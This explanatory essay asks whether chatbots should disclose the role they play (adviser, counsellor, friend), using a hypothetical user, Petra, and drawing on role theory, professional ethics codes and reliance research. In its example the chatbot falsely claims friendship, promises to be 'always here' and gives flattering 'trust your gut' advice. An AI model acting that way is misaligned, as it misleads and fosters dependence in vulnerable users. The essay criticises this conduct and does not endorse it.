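# Should an AI Disclose Which Role It Is Playing in a Conversation?

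## What a conversational role is and what disclosing it means

A conversational role is the capacity in which someone speaks to another person, such as adviser, counsellor or friend. The role determines what the listener may expect of the speaker and how much weight to give their words. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies) can play all three roles with the same person in one conversation, in much the same tone. Whether a chatbot should state its role depends partly on professional ethics, partly on law, and partly on how people use the advice they get.

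Petra, a payroll clerk, asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she should quit her job. The chatbot's maker sells it as an "assistant". Petra has four months of savings and no other job offer. The chatbot asks about her rent and notice period, compares the cost of leaving now with the cost of looking while employed, and recommends that she stay until she has a written offer. They exchange two more messages about the figures. So far, the chatbot's role is to advise her.

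In her fourth message Petra writes, "Honestly, I feel hopeless most days, and I don't think it's just the job." The chatbot drops the budget, replies that this sounds exhausting and asks how long she has felt this way. Its role has changed to counselling, and the next few messages are about her sleep and her evenings alone. In the seventh message she writes, "You're the only one I tell this stuff. Are you my friend?" The chatbot replies, "Of course I am. I'm always here for you." Its role has changed again, to befriending. In her eighth message Petra goes back to where she began and asks, "So should I just hand in my notice tomorrow?" The chatbot replies that she deserves to be happy and should trust her gut.

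Nobody announced either change. The last answer contradicts the first, and Petra cannot tell whether that is because she has described more of her situation or because she is now getting a friend's answer to a question she meant for an adviser.

### Positions, expectations and performances

Role theory has names for most of what happened to Petra. *Role*, an encyclopedia entry with a psychological half by Sarbin and a sociological half by Turner, starts from a position in a social structure and the behaviour that other people expect of whoever occupies it. Sarbin divides these expectations into actions, such as calling the roll or locking the doors, and qualities, such as being warm or sincere. An adviser's role consists mostly of actions and a friend's mostly of qualities. A chatbot can convey those qualities in a few warm sentences, which may be part of why it slips into friendship so easily.

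*AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the prescribed role, which is how people expect the occupant of a position to behave, from the enacted role, which is how the occupant actually behaves. The two can differ. A chatbot's prescribed role comes from its maker, its label or the instructions that a company places ahead of the conversation. Those instructions often include a persona, a character or professional identity for the model to adopt. The chatbot's enacted role is whatever it does, turn by turn. Petra's chatbot has three enacted roles but only one prescribed role, "assistant", which is vague enough to cover nearly anything.

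People place each other by asking "Who are you?", usually without noticing. Sarbin lists the cues they use: dress, posture, facial expression, and the "badges of office" that make the question unnecessary. Seeing a diploma on the wall and a box of tissues on the table, Petra would have recognized a therapist's office before anyone spoke. In a chat window, wording is nearly the only cue. If she misjudges the other party's role, she also misjudges her own, because roles come in pairs. As van Vuuren writes in *Roles* (2017), "Without a patient, there is no doctor." Petra could be a client, a patient or a friend here, and she would say different things as each.

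"Are you my friend?" is an example of what sociologists call altercasting, an attempt to settle which role the other party will play. Petra offers the chatbot the role of friend, and it accepts by replying "Of course I am." Two of Turner's postulates explain why that acceptance matters. One is that the same act means different things when it comes from different roles. "Hand in your notice" is a judgement about money and prospects when an adviser says it, but may only be a show of loyalty when a friend does. The other is that once roles have settled, people treat their expectations as legitimate, so a departure from them feels like a breach of trust. Petra might well feel let down if the chatbot went back to figures in the ninth message, even though the same reply would have suited her in the second.

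Three kinds of trouble need names.

In research on work, role ambiguity is employees' uncertainty about what their responsibilities are or what counts as success, according to *Role Stress*, a summary from QIC-WD, an American centre that studies the child-welfare workforce. With chatbots, the uncertainty that matters is the user's. Users may not know in what capacity the system is speaking, or they may mistake that capacity for another and feel no doubt at all. By the eighth message, for example, Petra could be quite sure that she has a friend.

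Role conflict arises when one party holds two roles with incompatible demands. For example, an adviser owes Petra a warning that four months' savings may not last, while she may feel that a friend owes her some support, and no reply to her eighth message can fully provide both. Van Vuuren uses the term "role strain" for conflicting demands within a single role.

Role drift is an unannounced change of role during a conversation, as in the fourth and seventh messages. Whether drift is a fault depends on what one takes a role to be. Van Vuuren sets out two accounts. In the first, the word comes from the roll of paper that carried an actor's part, so the script exists before anyone speaks and the actor should keep to it. In the second, the word comes from a Latin verb for turning, and people make their roles as they talk and can renegotiate them at every turn. If the script account fits chatbots,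 drift is a failure to follow the part, and one clear statement of the role at the start could be enough. If roles are negotiated throughout, a statement from the first message may be out of date by the fourth.

Petra's conversation looks more like negotiation, since she was the one who brought up the hopelessness and asked about friendship. If the chatbot had responded to the word "hopeless" with another question about rent, it would have kept to its role but failed her. Turner also cautions that although clear roles generally help people adjust, too much clarity can restrict them, and some overlap between roles may help people understand one another.

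### What each role lets a person expect

*When AI Gives Advice* (2025), like many products, separates a coach or counsellor bot, which offers structured and goal-oriented guidance, from a friend or companion bot, which offers warm and non-judgmental support. For Petra's purposes, "coach or counsellor" is too broad, since help with a career decision and help with hopelessness carry different obligations. The table lists what people ordinarily expect when a person plays each role. Professional codes turn several of these expectations into duties.

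| | Adviser | Counsellor | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interest comes first | The client's, on the question at hand; the adviser declares any stake of their own | The client's throughout; the counsellor keeps their own needs out of it | Neither's as a rule; each gives way at times |
| Confidentiality | Details stay within the business at hand | Strong, with known exceptions such as danger to life | A matter of loyalty, which nobody enforces |
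| Competence | Knowledge of the subject | Training in distress, and in recognising when someone needs more help | None needed |
| Candour | A straight answer, including unwelcome figures | Honest, but with attention to timing; may challenge how the client sees things | Frank, and also partial |
| Reciprocity | A fee, or thanks | One-way: the client confides and the counsellor does not | Both confide and both help |
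| How it ends | When the question is settled | By plan, with notice and a referral if needed | No planned end; it fades or breaks |

A chatbot fits some of these columns better than others. It can come fairly close to the adviser's, because Petra has a question that can be answered in text, and the exchange is over once she has her answer. Even then, the company behind the chatbot has its own interests, which have not been declared to her as an adviser's would be.

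The counsellor's column is harder. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, treats these three roles as overlapping in use but different in their risks and obligations. Grohol points out that therapy involves challenging a distorted thought and helping the person bear the discomfort, whereas companies optimise chatbots for engagement, which rewards agreement. A therapist's duty of care also continues after the session, through safety planning, ongoing risk assessment and the ability to bring in more help. By asking Petra how long she has felt hopeless, the chatbot has begun work that a counsellor would have to continue next week.

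The role of friend fits the chatbot worst, though its answer about friendship was its most confident in the conversation. No friend could keep the promise "I'm always here for you", because friends have jobs, families and bad weeks. Grohol reads "always there" as a sign of an asymmetry that human relationships seldom have. Petra cannot support the chatbot in return, because it has no bad weeks for her to help with. What she confides also goes into a company's records, under terms of service that few users read.

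### Three things a chatbot can disclose

"I'm an AI, not a person" is an identity disclosure, a statement of what kind of thing is producing the words. It would be equally true at every point in Petra's conversation, so it cannot help her tell the second message from the eighth.

"I'm not a licensed therapist, and nothing here is medical advice" is a disclaimer, a statement of what the system is not or cannot do. It rules out one role but leaves others open, such as being Petra's friend. Petra could also read it in the fourth message, believe it, and keep receiving what is effectively counselling.

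A role disclosure states the capacity in which the system is speaking and what that capacity does and does not include. In reply to the fourth message, the system might say, "Until now we've been weighing up your job. I can also listen and help you put this into words, but I can't diagnose or treat anything, and I can't check on you tomorrow." In reply to the seventh, it could say, "I can keep you company in this chat, but I can't be a friend the way a person can. I won't get in touch if you go quiet." Both examples tell Petra what the system can't offer, as a disclaimer does, but also what it can offer, which a disclaimer leaves out.

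In practice the kinds mix. "I'm an AI careers adviser, not a therapist" combines all three, so a researcher who tests that sentence will learn whether the combination works but not which part is responsible. A role disclosure can also be false. "I'm only here to talk about your career" describes a prescribed role, but if the chatbot then asks how Petra is sleeping, it is enacting a different role, and the statement has left her worse informed than if it had said nothing. A persona can mislead even more directly. "Dr Lane, your wellness coach" signals a role through a qualification that nobody holds.

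A system, or the company that offers it, can signal a role in several ways, which differ mainly in when they reach the user.

- A product label, such as "career coach" in an app store, reaches people before they have typed anything. It covers the prescribed role and cannot follow any drift.
- An opening message has room for more detail ("I can help you compare options and plan next steps"). By the time Petra mentions feeling hopeless, hers would have scrolled out of sight.
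- An announcement at a change of role comes when the information is of most use. The system has to detect the change first, though, and the announcement may interrupt someone at the moment she has decided to confide.
- A question to the user ("Do you want advice on this, or would you rather I just listened?") hands the choice over. It is altercasting done in the open, and it assumes that the user knows what she wants.
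- A periodic reminder arrives by the clock or by the number of messages. It needs no detection, and it takes no account of what is going on when it appears.

These forms can be combined. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), most of the design teams sketched opening sequences in which users set their expectations and redirect the chatbot, a cross between an opening message and a question. Participants also wanted one chatbot to serve several functions, so for them, clarity about roles did not require limiting the chatbot to one.

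### Reliance, overreliance and calibrated trust

Disclosure helps Petra only if it changes what she does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) draws on research into AI-assisted decisions to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Either can exist without the other. Someone may rate a system highly because it agrees with her, while someone else may distrust it but have to use it. Petra might say that she would never take life advice from a chatbot, yet still rely on one when deciding to quit her job.

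Reliance means acting on the system's output. Much of the work on measuring it uses a framework from research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that reliance typically means the judge accepts the advice. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

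A single number can combine the two. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, define calibrated trust as a difference between two probabilities:

calibrated trust = P(follow | correct advice) − P(follow | incorrect advice)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term is the share of correct advice that people follow. The second is the share of incorrect advice they follow, which is overreliance. A person who follows all the correct advice and none of the incorrect advice scores 1. Someone who follows all or none of the advice scores 0, because they aren't distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice.

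A hypothetical example shows why this matters for disclosure. Suppose users follow 90% of a chatbot's correct advice and 60% of its incorrect advice, so calibrated trust, the difference between the two rates, is 0.30. The company adds a disclaimer that makes users warier, and the rates fall to 70% and 40%. Overreliance has dropped by 20 percentage points, but calibrated trust is still 0.30, and users now reject more correct advice. Suppose the company tries a role disclosure instead and the rates become 85% and 35%. Calibrated trust rises to 0.50. Rates of 100% and 50% would also give 0.50, so both rates should be reported alongside the difference.

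The measure has weaknesses. Wadhwa and colleagues compute it from yes-or-no answers about whether a person will follow a piece of advice, because they hold that acting on advice is what counts in health care and that such answers are less distorted than ratings by the wish to please. These answers are better than a trust score, but they still don't record what people do. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person can also "follow" advice that merely matches what she had already decided. If Petra had made up her mind to stay before she opened the chatbot, its first recommendation changed nothing. Many experiments therefore record a decision before the advice and another after it, so they can count how often people switch from a wrong decision to correct advice and how often they keep a right decision despite incorrect advice.

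The formula also works only if someone can mark the advice as right or wrong. A question about a vaccination date qualifies. "Stay until you have an offer" barely does, since nobody can rerun Petra's year with the other choice, and "Are you my friend?" has no correct answer to check against. For companionship, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) includes other kinds of harm: dependency and what it calls emotional deference, where people turn to the AI to interpret their own feelings or other people's behaviour. Petra could follow only the good advice, score a perfect 1, and still no longer trust her own reading of a text from her sister until she has pasted it into the chat.

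## How human professions handle unclear and conflicting roles

Psychologists, counsellors and lawyers have long had to deal with the kind of confusion Petra is in, because many of them hold more than one role. A therapist may later have to testify about a patient. A lawyer who normally represents one side may mediate between two people, neither of whom is a client. Their professional bodies have settled on three increasingly strict rules: professionals must announce their role, announce any change of role and get consent to it, and refuse certain combinations of roles even with the client's informed consent.

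### Announcing the role

The American Psychological Association (APA) adopted its current ethics code in 2002 and has amended it since. Under standard 10.01, therapists tell clients as early as feasible what the therapy will involve, what it costs, who else takes part and where confidentiality ends. Couples need more explanation, since each partner may assume that the therapist is on their side. Crespo's *Common Issues in Couples Therapy* quotes standard 10.02, under which psychologists clarify at the outset which of the people are clients and what relationship they will have with each.

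Standard 3.07 covers services requested by a third party, such as a court, school or employer. The psychologist explains their role (therapist, consultant, diagnostician or expert witness), who the client is, how the information will probably be used, and any limits on confidentiality. Suppose Petra's employer had supplied her chatbot as a staff benefit. An opening message offering help with "work and stress" would be true, but it wouldn't tell her who the client is, how her information might be used or whether it is confidential, which she most needs to know before she types anything about quitting.

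The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) requires counsellors to explain, among other things, the goals, limits and risks of the service, their own qualifications, and what happens if they die. They must also review the rights and responsibilities of counsellor and client, in writing and aloud, and renew consent throughout the work. Psychotherapy researchers have run trials of role induction, an early explanation of what the therapist and client will each do.

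Lawyers have a duty that depends on what the listener believes. Model Rule 4.3, in the American Bar Association's *Transactions With Persons Other Than Clients*, applies when a lawyer acting for a client deals with someone who has no lawyer. States adapt the Model Rules into binding rules of their own. Under Rule 4.3, the lawyer must not state or imply that they are disinterested. If the lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that the other person misunderstands the lawyer's role, the lawyer must make reasonable efforts to correct the mistake. If that person's interests may conflict with the client's, the only legal advice the lawyer may give is to get a lawyer. A comment on Pennsylvania's version of the rule, in the Pennsylvania Code, explains that people with little experience of the law may take a lawyer for a disinterested authority even when the lawyer represents somebody else.

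A company lawyer's role can be unclear to employees interviewed during an internal investigation. Fisher (2025) explains in *Lawyers and Third-Party Neutrals* that company lawyers must make clear whom they represent and whom they do not. Lawyers call this disclosure an Upjohn warning, after a 1981 Supreme Court case.

Model Rule 2.4 requires a lawyer who mediates to tell parties without a lawyer that the mediator does not represent them and, if a party seems not to understand, to explain how a mediator's role differs from that of a lawyer with a client. The American Bar Association, in *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025), advises that the bare statement may be enough for people who use mediation often, but that first-timers should also get a chance to discuss what it means. Once mediators have explained the role, they must stay in it. They may not tell a party that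 a settlement is in her best interest, because she may rely on that as if it came from her own lawyer. If she asks for legal advice, the mediator explains the role again and suggests that she consult a lawyer.

The ABA also recognises that a stated role changes what the speaker may honestly say. A lawyer negotiating for a client may exaggerate somewhat, since the other side knows to discount it. A mediator who says "this is the best offer they'll make", knowing it to be false, commits misconduct, because people who have heard that the mediator is neutral have no reason to be suspicious. Announcing a role can therefore make listeners less cautious, and experimenters have looked for a similar effect when financial advisers disclose a conflict of interest. If Petra's chatbot had introduced itself as an impartial adviser, she would probably have trusted its figures more than those of an "assistant",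 and its maker would have had a higher standard to meet.

The lawyers' duty to correct a misunderstanding would have helped Petra more than an opening announcement, which would have been out of date by her fourth message. "You're the only one I tell this stuff. Are you my friend?" is a very clear warning of misunderstanding. She may not be mistaken yet, since she is asking, but she probably is after the AI replies, "Of course I am." The mediator's second explanation belongs at her eighth message, because she is asking for advice again, this time from an AI that has just called itself her friend.

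### Changing the role with consent

The American Counseling Association requires counsellors who change roles with a client to obtain informed consent, not just notify the client. They must also explain the client's right to refuse the services that go with the change and describe any financial, legal, personal or therapeutic consequences they anticipate. The association's examples include moving from individual to family counselling, from evaluating someone to treating them, and from counselling to mediating.

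The rule may get stricter. A 2026 draft of the American Counseling Association's next *ACA Code of Ethics* would have counsellors avoid changing roles except in exceptional circumstances, and document any change as well as obtain consent. The December 2024 draft of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* would have psychologists update the client's information, and the consent if relevant, when circumstances change. If unforeseen conflicts between roles emerged, psychologists would explain the conflict and the potential for bias, then clarify, modify or withdraw from a role as necessary. Standard 10.02 of the existing code already includes a similar duty for family work, and gives the example of a family therapist who may have to testify for one party in a divorce.

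A consent rule would have required the chatbot, at Petra's fourth message, to ask for her consent after disclosing its role and wait for her answer. Instead, she had no chance to refuse, and she might have wanted one, since she had come for help with a budget.

The comparison with counselling is imperfect because a counsellor changes a role that the client has contracted for, which gives them both something to compare the new role with, whereas Petra agreed only to an "assistant". Nobody would want a consent procedure to come before a reply to "I feel hopeless most days", so consent can wait for a sentence or two. A decent human adviser would first say something kind and might ask whether she was safe. The American Psychological Association's draft makes a comparable allowance for emergencies, when psychologists may provide services they lack the training for until the emergency is over or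 appropriate services become available.

A more basic difference is that a human careers adviser who heard Petra's fourth message would probably not change roles at all, because their competence is limited. They would sympathise, suggest someone qualified, and perhaps go back to the figures. A chatbot can produce a plausible next line for any role, so the question of consent comes up far more often with chatbots than with people.

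### Combinations that professionals refuse

A professional who holds a second role with the same client, such as friend or employer, is in a multiple relationship. Standard 3.05 of the APA code, as reproduced in a Lumen Learning psychology course, bars such a relationship if it could reasonably be expected to impair the psychologist's objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or if it otherwise risks exploitation or harm. Multiple relationships that carry no such risk are not unethical. The test makes no exception for willing clients, since telling a client about impaired judgement does not correct it.

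The American Counseling Association prohibits particular combinations of roles. Counsellors may not have sexual or romantic relationships with current clients, or with former clients for five years after their last professional contact. They may not counsel friends or relatives about whom they cannot stay objective. They also may not have a "personal virtual relationship" with a current client. The draft glossary of the *ACA Code of Ethics* gives the example of adding the client as a friend on a social network.

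Karen Kitchener's *Dual Role Relationships* (1988) uses role theory to explain why a client's agreement is not enough to justify a dual role. The more incompatible the expectations attached to the two roles, the greater the potential for harm through misunderstanding and disappointment. The more the roles' obligations diverge, the greater the risk of divided loyalties and lost objectivity. The more power and prestige the professional has relative to the client, the greater the risk of exploitation. Unequal power also makes agreement unreliable, because a client who depends on a professional may find it hard to refuse a proposal from them.

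Strasburger, Gutheil and Brodsky's *On Wearing Two Hats* (1997) deals with psychotherapists who also serve as expert witnesses in their own patients' cases. A therapist is the patient's ally, works largely from the patient's account, and has little reason to check it against other evidence. An expert witness has to check it and report conclusions that may damage the patient's case. The patient speaks to the therapist in confidence, whereas an expert witness warns the person beforehand that the court may hear what they say. Disclosure does little to resolve the conflict, because a patient warned on the first day may hold back in therapy, and one warned a year later has already talked. The usual remedy is to have different people do the two jobs.

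A therapist summoned to court can still limit their role to that of a fact witness. The American Counseling Association distinguishes a fact witness, who testifies only about facts and observations, from an expert witness, who testifies from knowledge and evaluation. When the law or an institution requires a psychologist to hold more than one role, the APA relies on disclosure, so the psychologist explains what each role involves and how far confidentiality extends.

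By Kitchener's measures, the roles of adviser and counsellor are fairly close. Both put Petra's interests first, and advising her well about her notice period need not make it harder to respond well to her hopelessness. The roles of counsellor and friend are much further apart, because a friend's loyalty can make it harder to tell Petra that her plan is rash.

By the counsellors' standards, the chatbot should have turned down the friendship. Saying "I'm speaking as your friend now" in the eighth message would have accurately disclosed its role, but the advice would have been just as bad. The risk of exploitation comes from the company, which has an interest in keeping her engaged.

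### Crossings, violations and the charge of defensiveness

Professionals can step outside a role without doing harm. In *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), Gutheil and Gabbard call any departure from usual practice a boundary crossing, and a crossing that harms the patient a boundary violation. They test for a crossing by asking whether this is what a therapist does. The American Counseling Association similarly lets counsellors attend a client's wedding or visit a client's sick relative in hospital, provided they weigh the risks, take precautions such as consent and supervision, and record their reasons, beforehand if feasible.

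"That sounds exhausting" was a welcome crossing for a chatbot helping with a budget. "I'm always here for you" is harder to classify. On its own, it may only be an overstatement, but if Petra stops calling her sister because of it, it looks like part of a violation. The distinction between crossings and violations has a real weakness as a guide to conduct, because the harm that separates them may not appear until much later.

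Arnold Lazarus argued in *How Certain Boundaries and Ethics Diminish Therapeutic Effectiveness* (1994) that many therapists keep strict boundaries out of fear of licensing boards and lawsuits, and that clients get worse care as a result. Critics also say the rules suit large cities, where therapists and clients need never meet outside the office. In a village, or a small religious or immigrant community, the only therapist who speaks a person's language may also be a neighbour, and a therapist who refuses any second role may leave people without help.

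In the same year, Debra Borys replied to Lazarus that boundaries exist to make therapy effective, even if they also protect the therapist. A client who knows the limits of the relationship can speak without wondering what the therapist wants in return. Professional bodies also make allowances for culture. Counsellors who are offered a gift consider its value and the client's motive, and recognise that in some cultures a small gift is a token of respect. In the APA's draft, psychologists accept that multiple roles are more likely in work with families and communities, and "take care to ethically negotiate" them. Gutheil and Gabbard complained in 1998 that regulators and courts were applying their concept too rigidly. If they were right, a flexible standard serves clients better than a strict one, but it depends on someone who knows the client well enough to judge which exceptions will help.

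### When friendliness is part of the job

Peer supporters help people through something they have experienced themselves, such as addiction or migration. The work depends on that shared experience and on treating each other as equals, so a rule that helpers can't also be friends would make it impossible.

*Peer supporters' mental health and emotional wellbeing needs* (Kane, Portman and colleagues, 2023) draws on five interviews and one focus group with a total of 11 peer supporters in North East England. The supporters valued the flexibility of the role. Rachel, who supported survivors of sexual violence, described it as whatever the person needs at the time. But that flexibility also left supporters unsure where the job ended. Jeremy, who worked with veterans, took a call at around 11:30 on a Saturday from a man threatening to kill himself, and another man sent him abusive emails when drunk.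 Some supporters got messages outside working hours that felt more like contact between friends. Kane and colleagues link this role ambiguity to stress, conflict and exhaustion.

Lisa, who supported migrants, said that she would want a professional peer supporter to wear a badge. She explained that nobody has to read it, because "that boundary is created all of a sudden" and the wearer is no longer on your level. The badge makes the role clear but reduces the equality that peer support offers. It also has an advantage over anything a chatbot can display, since a typed statement of role works only if Petra reads it.

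Kane and colleagues call their study exploratory, and with eleven participants from one region it cannot show how common any of this is. They interviewed only supporters, so the study leaves open whether the people they helped were confused too. The harm it records was to the supporters. A chatbot does not wear out, so it avoids that harm but also lacks a useful limit. Louise, who worked in addiction recovery, sometimes had to step back and let colleagues take over when a disclosure stirred up her own past. A chatbot has no comparable limit that would make it hand Petra on to someone else.

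Kane and colleagues recommend training that defines the role clearly and teaches supporters how to keep boundaries. They do not suggest making supporters less friendly. A companion chatbot could likewise be warm within limits that it states, but it could not truthfully say "I've been there too," because it lacks the lived experience that qualifies the supporters.

### What stands behind a professional's statement

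A chatbot can announce a role as easily as a counsellor can. The counsellor's announcement is worth more because of the arrangements around it.

Members of the American Psychological Association (APA) commit themselves to its ethics code, and licensing boards that adopt the code can impose their own penalties. A psychologist who misdescribes a role may lose the right to practise, and in many places the law restricts who can use the title. Licensing boards have no such power over chatbots. Under the APA's draft code, psychologists who help to create or use tools such as conversational AI should make reasonable efforts to see that the tools follow the code's core principles. But that passage is in the aspirational part of the draft, which the APA does not enforce, and it applies to the psychologist rather than the company.

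When a trainee provides therapy, the client learns that the therapist is in training and who the supervisor is. The draft adds the supervisor's contact details, so the client has someone to call if the trainee goes beyond the stated role. Petra's chatbot could make the same statement, but it would have no supervisor to name. Staff at the company may review samples of conversations, but none of them is responsible for hers.

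Professionals who mislead clients about their role have to answer for it themselves. Breaking an ethics code does not by itself make them legally liable, as both associations point out, but a client can complain to the association or go to court. If a chatbot calls itself a friend, any penalty would fall on the company, probably long after the conversation and after a dispute about what the product was for.

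Human professions rely on each practitioner being a single, continuous person, and this is the hardest feature to replace in an AI. Professionals separate therapy from evaluation by giving the jobs to two people, so that the evaluator does not know what the patient told the therapist. A company could offer Petra a "Coach" in one window and a "Companion" in another, but if both run on the same model and draw on the same stored memory, they are separate mostly in name. An update can also change the model behind a name she has trusted for months. Counsellors must tell clients what will happen to their care if the counsellor dies or can no longer work, and must help arrange for treatment to continue during interruptions. Petra's only assurance is the product's message "I'm always here for you", even though its maker can withdraw the product.

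## Arguments for and against requiring an AI to state its role

No licensed professional is accountable for what a chatbot says, so arguments for requiring chatbots to state their role need a basis other than professional codes. Most start from the premise that what one party owes another depends on their relationship.

### What people expect of different relationships

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, says it cannot discuss the user's personal life, and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This reply looks like a fault if the chatbot is a mental health screener in a wellness app, and the user might well complain. If the chatbot is a maths tutor or a financial adviser, the refusal looks like a sensible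 limit. The user may still feel frustrated, or embarrassed at having said too much, but will find it easier to accept. An "assistant" like Petra's falls between these cases because its label does not settle whether it should talk about hopelessness.

The Relational Norms model, which Earp and several co-authors first developed for relationships between humans, explains why the same reply can be right in one context and wrong in another. Every society faces coordination problems, and the model sorts the solutions into four "cooperative functions".

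- Care means helping someone because they need it, without expecting a particular benefit in return.
- Transaction means exchanging benefits and keeping track of them, so that neither side exploits the other.
- Hierarchy coordinates people who have unequal authority, ideally to the advantage of both.
- Mating covers finding and keeping a sexual partner, and often raising children.

Each type of relationship prescribes some of these functions and forbids others, more or less strongly. Parents owe young children a great deal of care and have authority over them, and nearly every society forbids mating between the two. Close friends owe each other care and usually avoid keeping accounts. The norms for a boss and an employee call for transaction and hierarchy and discourage mating. People judge conduct against the relationship's profile of norms. They condemn a parent who leaves a hungry child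 unfed much more harshly than a restaurant owner who turns away someone who can't pay. In an American sample, these profiles predicted moral judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

When Petra's chatbot agrees to be her friend, it invites her to expect care that doesn't depend on what she gives back. It may also change what she thinks she owes the chatbot. She might feel disloyal about closing her account, for example. Earp and colleagues point out that when one system combines several roles, users can't tell which norms the system will follow or which they should follow themselves.

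The model describes people's expectations but does not show that they are justified, so it cannot establish a duty to disclose. People also may not apply the same expectations to machines. For *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 432 American adults about seven relationships, describing each as either between two humans or between a human and a superintelligent AI ten years from now. Participants often resisted applying norms of care and mating to the AI. They also wanted humans to keep at least equal authority in nearly every case, even when the human was a student and the AI a teacher. But these are considered opinions about an imagined machine, and someone who holds them could still respond to an AI that says "I'm always here for you" as she would to a friend.

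Relationships with chatbots are also "layered", meaning that there is a company behind the chatbot. Earp and colleagues compare this with hiring a nanny. The parents pay the nanny, who cares for the child and has some authority over the child. If the parents can no longer afford the nanny, they will prepare the child for the change because they care about the child. A chatbot company can likewise end or alter the relationship, but it has no built-in concern for the user. When an update to Replika, a companion app, stopped its characters from returning sexual advances, some users reported real harm. In the model's terms, the company had dropped the mating norm and kept the care norm. A full role disclosure would therefore have to identify who sets the role and can change it.

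### The case for disclosure

Consent gives the most direct argument. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, ask what would make a relationship with an AI assistant appropriate. They propose that it should benefit users, leave them room to grow, respect their autonomy and meet their needs. Respect for autonomy usually requires consent, which is valid only if the person is capable of giving it, gives it freely and knows the relevant facts. An argument for disclosure follows:

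1. A person validly consents to a relationship only if she knows the facts that matter to her decision.
2. The capacity in which the other party speaks is one of those facts, because it determines what she can expect.
3. A chatbot's capacity can change during a conversation without the user noticing.
4. So the chatbot should tell her when it changes.

The argument for consent is strong when a user reveals something sensitive or makes a decision because of the AI's role, and weak when she is chatting about football. One might object that ordinary conversation needs no consent procedure, since a stranger on a train can become a confidant without either person agreeing to it. But the stranger keeps no record and gets off at the next stop, whereas Petra's confidences go to a company, and she may quit her job because of what she hears. By the same argument, accepting the terms of service is not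 enough, even for someone who reads them. Manzini and colleagues note that users of a general-purpose assistant will struggle to foresee at the start what they will use it for. They leave open what a better consent procedure would look like.

A different argument concerns trust:

1. Trust in a speaker is justified only in the role that earned it.
2. People carry trust from one role into another when nothing marks the change.
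3. So something should mark the change.

The opening premise is a little too strict, because an accountant who is honest about your tax is probably also honest about the car they are selling you. But Petra's chatbot gave her careful figures in its early messages and told her to trust her gut in the last one, so its behavior in one role was a poor guide to its behavior in another. Experiments are needed to find out whether people carry trust across roles.

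*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) explains why the standards change with the role. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give enough information, say what they have grounds to believe, keep to the point and speak clearly. These maxims apply almost everywhere, but how to satisfy them depends on the kind of conversation. Scientific discussion requires evidence and a clear line between fact and opinion. Democratic debate also requires civility and a willingness to give reasons. Storytelling relaxes the requirement of truth. By the same reasoning, "trust your gut" may be acceptable as encouragement but poor as advice. The paper suggests that a chatbot could supply context the user is missing, including what kind of conversation they are having and its purpose. This proposal, which the paper calls "context construction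 and elucidation", is close to role disclosure.

The argument from deception makes a stronger accusation:

1. Someone who causes a false belief, could foresee it and could easily correct it, but leaves it in place, is deceiving the person who holds it.
2. "Of course I am" leads some users to believe, falsely, that they have a friend.
3. The company can foresee this and could have the chatbot correct it.
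4. So a company that leaves the belief in place is deceiving those users.

Accusing the company of deception, rather than the program, avoids the question of whether a program can intend to deceive. The argument doesn't cover users who are only pretending. Earp and colleagues allow that people may treat a companion as a kind of immersive fiction, and nobody who asks for a detective story is misled when the detective swears revenge. But Petra asked a sincere question, and answering it accurately would have been a very small burden on the company.

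Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply a different test to each kind of sentence. An assertion should be true, a promise should be kept, and an expression of feeling presupposes a speaker that can feel. They treat "I'm always here for you" as a promise, and they advise against promises from chatbots that lack a persistent identity or the means to act. They are more lenient about expressions of feeling. A therapy chatbot may be justified in saying "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient and the system is open about the nature of the interaction. On this view, disclosure can justify some expressions of warmth that would otherwise mislead.

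*Disclosure By Design* (2026) defends a narrower standard, under which an AI should always admit to being an AI when asked but can perform a role. It counts "Are you my girlfriend?" as a question about role. By this standard, Petra's chatbot did nothing wrong, since she never asked whether it was human. The distinction works better for a customer-service agent, who can do the whole job in text, than for a friend. Performing friendship involves claims about loyalty and availability, which can be false even when everybody knows the speaker is a machine.

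### The therapeutic misconception

Patients who join a clinical trial run by their own doctor often assume that the doctor has chosen the treatment for their benefit. The trial's purpose is to produce knowledge, and patients who don't understand this have not given fully informed consent. Research ethicists call this mistake the therapeutic misconception. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) applies the term to people who overestimate a mental health chatbot's ability to provide therapy and underestimate its limits.

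In one hypothetical case, a patient named Jane has lost her job and lives a long way from her therapist. The therapist offers her a $10-a-month chatbot that will track her moods, provide cognitive behavioural therapy when she is distressed, and send the therapist weekly reports. Jane feels better within a month and tells the chatbot things she never told her therapist. Then a new job makes her anxious again, and she mentions suicidal thoughts. The chatbot asks how severe her depression is, recommends exercises, lists helplines and alerts the therapist, who phones her. Everything has worked as designed, but Jane is disappointed because she expected the chatbot to care for her as her therapist did.

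Jane's case is a problem for supporters of disclosure, because the therapist had told her what the chatbot was for. Months of being listened to seem to have influenced her more than that explanation did. But the case is invented, so it can't show whether disclosure doesn't work, or whether a single statement at the start is too little and the chatbot should have repeated its limits as Jane began to confide in it.

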